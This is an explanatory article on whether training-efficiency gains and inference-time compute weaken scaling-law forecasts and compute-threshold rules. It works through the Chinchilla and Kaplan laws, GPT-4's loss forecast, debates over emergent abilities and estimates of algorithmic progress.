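# Do inference-time compute and training efficiency undermine scaling-law forecasts?

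## What a scaling-law forecast claims

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the computation, model size and data used in training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have improved fairly regularly as developers increased all three. Forecasters apply this formula to larger models that nobody has trained yet, and legislators rely on the same regularity when they write safety rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Two developments complicate such forecasts. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less training computation, and a trained model can do more when its user lets it compute for longer on each task.

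### Basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Once training has set their values, people call them the model's weights. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unpredictable" might be three tokens.

Training a model and running it both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimal places. "Compute" here means the total number of these operations. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled, and the number of operations a chip performs per second to the car's speed. The totals are so large that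 people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, called an order of magnitude.

Training compute follows roughly from the size of the model and the amount of text. For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens in training, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how that parameter should change. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this rule to estimate the training compute of 809 models. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

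Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better. If the model gave a probability of one half to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks, for example by having it attempt mathematics problems and reinforcing the attempts that reach the right answer.

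Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. It therefore hardly mattered whether a figure for "training compute" included both. It matters now because developers have since scaled up post-training quickly. Pistillo and colleagues use "training compute" to mean only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

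Inference means running the finished model. One pass through GPT-3 produces one token and takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took as much compute as a trillion passes, so the compute for a single answer seemed negligible by comparison. Reasoning models, however, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents that work with software tools can use millions of tokens on one task. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write during one attempt.

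A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. FrontierMath, for example, consists of expert-level mathematics problems, and a program checks the answers.

### The chain from spending to risk

A compute-based forecast consists of four inferences: from spending to training compute, from compute to loss, from loss to benchmark scores, and from scores to what a model can do in the world and what harm it could cause. Each inference can introduce errors, and different people rely on different inferences.

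Spending on AI hardware has grown very fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that 100,000 of his company's chips trained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, PC Gamer reports. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters extrapolate such trends. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses investment and the distribution of compute among models to project 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

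But a company's budget is not enough to determine the size of its next training run, because the same money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI concludes that the company very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Anthropic may be a similar case. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic said its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply to the post points out that this statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the largest ones could still exceed that figure.

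The step from compute to loss is the most regular of the four. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that compute is used as a proxy for capability partly because this step is predictable. Developers depend on it most directly. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and use the curve to choose the model size and data for a run they can afford only once.

Scores are harder to predict than loss. A score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Like many forecasters, Mertens and colleagues do not use loss and instead relate compute directly to scores, in their case on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In their data, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79. That would take a model from 10 per cent to about 20, from 50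 to 69, or from 90 to 95. They also find that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier, but only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. A forecast of the best score that anyone will reach is therefore better supported than a forecast for one particular model.

The last step, from scores to abilities and risks, is the least settled. Developers can tune a model to the benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. Harm also depends on circumstances outside the model, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that training compute doesn't account for how models spread through the economy. Regulators who set a compute threshold nevertheless presume risk directly from training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training and an authority can verify it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues recommend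 it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The existing thresholds all count training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

### A moving curve and a movable score

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP of training compute with present methods, and a new method needs only a quarter as much. A developer can now reach that capability with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or spend 10^25 FLOP and get a model as good as one that would previously have taken 4 × 10^25. On a graph of capability against compute, the whole curve moves to the left. For example, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, although according to Epoch AI the two used the same amount of training compute. Forecasters try to allow for such gains by converting actual compute into "effective compute", the amount an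 older method would have needed for the same result.

A larger token budget changes a model's results without changing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon here is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model has a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so on a graph of time horizon against training compute the model is a vertical line instead of a single point.

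The length of that line depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), raising the budget on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to ten million tokens increased scores by 0.3 points.

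### Correctable shifts, wider forecasts and broken relations

Neither complication ruins a forecast merely by existing. What matters is whether the forecaster can measure it. A simple formula makes this easier to see. Let the score S depend on training compute C and on the passage of time t in years:

S = f(log₁₀ C + g × t)

Here f is the S-shaped curve, and g is the yearly gain from better methods, in orders of magnitude. If g is steady and known, the forecaster can include it in the formula, and the gains don't make the forecast less accurate. With g at 0.5, roughly a threefold gain each year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now should score like a run of 10^26 today. A forecaster who left g out would soon notice the mistake, because new models would beat the forecast by a growing margin. The formula can also include the effect of inference compute where that effect is regular.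 For example, AISI finds that on its cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same absolute amount to the success rate.

A shift of unknown size does more damage to a forecast. Epoch AI's overview estimates that training efficiency, including post-training, improves around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If either extreme held for two years, the total gain would be 4-fold or 2,500-fold. A run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would therefore be equivalent to between 4 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP at today's efficiency. More compute still means a better model, other things equal, but the forecast spans almost three orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the forecaster makes the interval too narrow, new models will repeatedly fall outside it.

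The relation breaks if training compute, C, no longer helps distinguish strong models from weak ones in practice. Unlimited gains from inference could cause this, because a small training run would then not rule out any level of capability. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, could also cause it, because the smaller model's compute total usually leaves out the stronger model's compute. If the relation broke, the ranking of models by training compute would no longer resemble their ranking by capability, even among models of the same date with the same token budget.

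One reversal is not enough to show that training efficiency undermines scaling-law forecasts. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, although a ranking by training compute alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques that let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold at equal performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training now achieves what previously took $200 million and $2 million. Now that the size of this shift is roughly known, forecasters can include it next time, but it was much harder to include beforehand.

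The diagnosis can also differ between abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the scores that post-trained models can attain with a given amount of pre-training compute. Those attainable scores were stable over time for most tasks but kept changing for mathematical reasoning, so a single correction for all tasks would be wrong for some of them.

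### Two views of training compute

One view is that training compute is becoming a less useful predictor. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that as developers put more of their compute into inference, a model from a modest training run may perform like one from a much larger run, which complicates any rule based on training compute. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had already called the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

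On the other view, training compute still limits what a model can do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget. On a set of difficult science questions in the paper's data, a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needs 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP reaches with 111,000.

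Both views can be right. Ord grants that inference techniques plateau and that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute. Training compute can set a ceiling on capability and still be a poor guide to any one model, if the models below the ceiling vary widely enough. The ceiling also depends on the methods available at the time, and a better method raises it for every training run of the same size.

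## Predicting loss and benchmark scores from training compute

A forecast usually begins with loss. The forecaster uses the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D to turn a compute budget into N parameters and D tokens, and then works out what loss a model of that size would reach on that much text. The standard formula for this comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

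L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text rarely determines which token comes next. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A / N^α by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts B / D^β by 18 per cent.

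The rule for compute is a good approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models, and their totals ranged from 1 per cent below 6 × N × D to 10 per cent above it.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In their law for compute, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The law has no floor like E, although they noted that the curve must eventually flatten. They also concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large, but the training text only 1.8 times as long.

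Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters and should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

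DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, the model the formula is now named after. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher, so better allocation alone had improved training efficiency.

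The constants held up less well than the rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours and positions in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as the original team confirmed. Stopping early also made the margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Chinchilla's own 20. The revised constants imply about 20, in line with two other methods in the original paper.

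*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use may train a smaller model on more text to save on inference.

### A worked example

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20 × N, so C is 120 × N² and N is √(C/120). A budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the size penalty is 0.076 and the data penalty is 0.151. Adding both to E gives a loss of 1.92.

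| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, revised constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Additional compute brings diminishing returns. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.066, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by only 0.047, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute. Each tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the remaining gap between the loss and E, which is 1.69, so the loss approaches E without reaching it. This is why E is called the irreducible loss. The model gives the correct token a typical probability of 14.7 per cent at 10^24 FLOP and 16.5 per cent at 10^26, and the upper limit is 18.5 per cent.

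The floor depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 1.85 on one company's data can't be compared with 1.85 on another's. The floor doesn't limit what a model can do.

The floor is also hard to estimate. The revised constants put it at 1.82, above the loss that the published constants predict for 10^26 FLOP, so two fits to largely the same experiments differ on whether a loss of 1.80 is possible. They differ less on the rate of progress. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 34 per cent of the remaining gap above the floor under the revised constants, and 29 per cent under the published ones. A prediction for 10^26 FLOP also extrapolates to about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than their formula implies.

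### The forecast of GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted a curve with an irreducible term, L(C) = aC^b + c, and made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, according to the report, which shows it on a graph but gives no figure for the error.

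OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

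OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average loss and its average success rate on programming problems that small models could sometimes solve. The restriction matters because the method extrapolates from small models' success rates, and a rate close to zero is very hard to measure. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no advance forecast for the bar exam or the other exams GPT-4 became known for. It says that some abilities remain hard to predict and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had got worse with size and GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the predictions.

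### How well loss forecasts work now

Forecasts within one family of models still work. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted training runs at Meta of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent throughout its training. This extrapolation was much shorter than OpenAI's, because the 7-billion-parameter model used only about three times the compute of the next largest.

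Loss changes so slowly at large scale that, in the worked example, even a 0.5 per cent error in predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.5.

Small training runs take little compute but can produce misleading forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) they tried at each size. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are harder to tune, as 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A team that tunes its small models badly will measure losses that are too high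 at the small end and therefore draw the curve too steep. Even with good tuning, small errors compound when the curve is extended.

The choice of formula adds its own error. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula that had about a sixth of the error on the farthest extrapolations when both were fitted to only part of one dataset. The two did about equally well when fitted to all the data.

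### From loss to benchmark scores

Few people care about loss for its own sake, but the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores is harder to extrapolate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe it with a simple formula for the share of correct answers Q:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark, unrelated to those in the loss formula. Suppose that multiplying compute by some factor cuts the right-hand side to a third. If it starts at 9, repeating that multiplication takes it to 3, 1, 1/3 and 1/9, and the score rises from 0.01 per cent to 5, 37, 72 and 89 per cent. A forecaster who had seen only the first two scores would have little reason to expect the third.

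All-or-nothing scoring can make the rise look even more sudden. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time scores 0.1 per cent, assuming errors are independent. At 80 per cent per token it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports an apparent jump of this kind in arithmetic, where the version with 175 billion parameters did much better than the next largest, with 13 billion.

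Abilities that appear suddenly with scale are called "emergent", and researchers disagree about how many of the jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of them result from how the abilities are scored. Progress was mostly smooth when they plotted continuous measures instead, though they accepted that some genuine jumps could exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

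The two positions have similar implications for forecasting, because both allow it within limits. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster can predict the smooth measure and convert it into a score, but the conversion magnifies errors. In the ten-token example, a forecast of 90 per cent per token, give or take two points, gives a score anywhere between 28 and 43 per cent. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports this problem on a word-unscrambling task, where the conversion back to exact-match accuracy was too noisy to be useful. If Du and colleagues are right, a forecaster can predict when the loss will cross the threshold, but only after some model has crossed it, because its location is unknown until then.

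### How often scores follow a predictable curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre and colleagues, 2024), and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Gadre and colleagues had reported success because they predicted the average error over 17 selected tasks, which can change smoothly with scale even when the errors on individual tasks do not.

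The results also depended on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. One known difference between the two setups was the number of answer choices.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted their formula to 12 benchmarks. They used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their predictions missed by two percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Predicting scores directly from compute gave a relative error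 of about 2 per cent, against more than 6 per cent when they predicted loss first and then converted it to scores, because the second step amplified the errors of the first.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a clean S-curve could count as a failure. The Apple team allowed S-curves, used a single training method, excluded scores less than five points above chance from its fits, and extrapolated less than one order of magnitude. Neither 18 out of 46 nor 12 out of 12 is a general success rate. Together, the results suggest that short-range forecasts are fairly safe for familiar benchmarks on which models already score well above chance. There is much less evidence to support forecasts for tasks that no current model can do, which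 are often the subject of safety forecasts.

### Fitting across released models

Outsiders can't train a series of models to forecast a company's next one, but they can collect the scores of models that many developers have released, estimate the compute used to train each, and fit a curve to the data. An early example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Mertens and colleagues' analysis of 809 models is another.

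*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. The top score would be a poor guide because a few outliers would determine it. The estimated score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

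The boundary is more regular than the scores of the pre-trained models below it, among which a model trained with more compute often does worse than one trained with less. Pre-trained models already come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they fall well short of it in mathematics and instruction-following, so the forecast in those areas depends heavily on post-training.

Fits of this kind cover the variety of real models, but they don't isolate the effect of compute. Companies that can afford very large runs may also have better data and researchers, and the fitted curve doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of compute. A developer that only multiplied its budget by ten might therefore gain less than the curve implies. The boundary also describes only the models in the collection, so models built with a method that few of them used could already exceed it.

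### When the fit stops applying

Every such curve assumes that the next model is made in the same way as the earlier ones. If a better method moves the curve, as Chinchilla's did, new models keep beating the forecast. For the 98 per cent boundary, clearly more than 2 per cent of new models landing above it is a sign that the curve has moved.

Forecasts also depend on the training data staying comparable. The Chinchilla formula counts tokens but doesn't account for their quality, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used each piece of text less than once on average. When the Apple team trained on general web text alone, its models improved predictably on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Loss is a reliable proxy for ability only while the training data stay the same, according to work that Lourie and colleagues build on in their 2026 experiments.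 If two models have equal loss on the same test text but clearly different benchmark scores, a difference in training data is a likely cause.

A forecast of a benchmark score also holds only if the way the model is used stays fixed, including the prompt, the number of attempts and the token budget. Forecast failures caused by changing any of these are the easiest to detect, because the same weights get different scores.

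Finally, the curve may bend outside the range of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues checked for this by fitting the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results separately, and the three fits gave different predictions. A forecaster can run the same check before extrapolating far.

When forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the size of the error doesn't show which assumption failed. Retesting old and new models with identical prompts and token budgets can rule out a change in how the models are used. If the new models still do better at equal training compute, and the scaling curve has not bent at that scale, the methods or the data have improved.

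## Correcting the forecast for better training methods

To apply a scaling curve to a model trained two years from now, a forecaster must estimate how much training methods will have improved by then.

### Effective compute

If an older method A needs five times as much compute as a newer method B to reach the same loss, the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is 5. This gain converts the compute actually spent on B into effective compute:

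effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

The forecaster can then read B's predicted loss off A's old curve at the effective compute, which in this case is the same as shifting the curve left by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Successive gains multiply, so forecasters usually state them as a yearly factor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in hardware spending and threefold in training efficiency. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year.

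Sliding the curve is only correct if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If method A reaches some level of performance with compute C, method B reaches it with C / f(C). If f(C) increases with C, the curve gets steeper as well as sliding, and a gain measured on small models understates the gain on large ones. The gain is undefined at levels of performance that method A can't reach with any amount of compute.

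### Two ways to estimate the yearly gain

One method is to choose a fixed score, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through them. The slope gives the yearly gain in training efficiency. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the least compute a major developer used to train a model that reached 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, fell from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When they included smaller developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

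As that difference suggests, the result can depend on a handful of models. It also depends on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute image-recognition models needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months. Comparing models released close together can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, that would be a fivefold gain per month, or more than 200 million-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied this method to a capability score that combines many benchmarks, and its estimates of the yearly gain ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

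The other method is to fit one formula to all the models at once, with the date as an additional variable. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts, and added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

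Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more productive. A 2023 model therefore counts as larger and trained on more text than a 2012 model with the same N and D. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b when N and D stay the same.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency per year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. Of the roughly 90 versions of the formula they tried, the ten that predicted best gave a similar median halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

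If this rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain that large between two models in their data, and that their result doesn't show that a very small model could now match a much larger one. Their estimate also leaves out post-training and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

### Unequal developers

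The formula assumes that all models released on the same date are equally efficient. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, and that this may affect how much data and compute they choose to use.

The yearly gain in data efficiency is the yearly fall in loss with a fixed amount of data, divided by the fall in loss from using more data. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, which makes the denominator too large and the estimated gain too small. But developers with better methods might instead use less data, because they can beat their competitors without using more. The estimated gain is then too large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent when good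 methods went with more data, and as 93 per cent when they went with less.

Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and that the compute needed halves every six years instead of every eight months.

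Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and much of the difference could instead arise because Ho and colleagues left the floor E out of most versions of their formula. A curve without a floor needs a smaller exponent to fit losses that are levelling off. The estimated effect of time also shrinks, so the ratio between it and the exponent can stay about the same. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out the floor made no practical difference to their halving times.

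However, Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. They estimate a separate level of efficiency for each developer, which removes part of the bias that Whitfill describes. They still find that efficiency across the field rose 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest models in their data, or about 3.5-fold a year. A ninefold overstatement therefore looks unlikely for those years. But nearly all of the efficiency gain came before mid-2024, and their estimates show no further gain after that.

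Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for it. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain per year, with an interval of twofold to fiftyfold, is his best guess after reviewing the later evidence in February 2026. It is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it covers post-training, which none of the published estimates fully captures. Some estimates from newer models are also higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold a year, and another analysis in Ho's review has a median of sixteenfold. Ho also calculated a rate of between twofold and fivefold from the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3.

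Several published halving times fall between six and eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that they don't all measure the same thing, since one measures the compute needed to run a model.

### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold efficiency gain per year is hard to reconcile with the history of model design. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have been about a million times as efficient, yet Ho notes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

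Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They ran ablations, in which they replaced one component of a small model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The components included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and how the model represents the order of tokens. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

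The largest change they studied was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM, a common design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can refer directly to any earlier token in the passage. Together, this switch and the other improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying their separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of individual inventions is therefore likely to overstate the total.

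Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total gain for small models was below 100-fold, far less than 22,000-fold. They propose that most of the remaining gain appears only in larger training runs.

To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widens because, on the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute removes 19 per cent of the Transformer's remaining loss above the floor but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's. When a Transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore grow about 24-fold to keep up. By contrast, undoing the main changes to Transformers since 2017 hardly affected the slope of their curve.

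Switching from Kaplan's rule for model size to Chinchilla's is another gain that grows with scale, because Kaplan's rule wastes more compute in very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

The total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and together with the Chinchilla rule it accounts for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 per cent. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

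This also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the model. The efficiency of this series rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The gain over LSTMs keeps growing as long as training runs do, even without new inventions.

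The experiments support the claim that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, but the total is very uncertain. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and training one took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule, so the extrapolation covers almost five orders of magnitude of compute. Even with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485-fold if the difference between their slopes were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25 per cent larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

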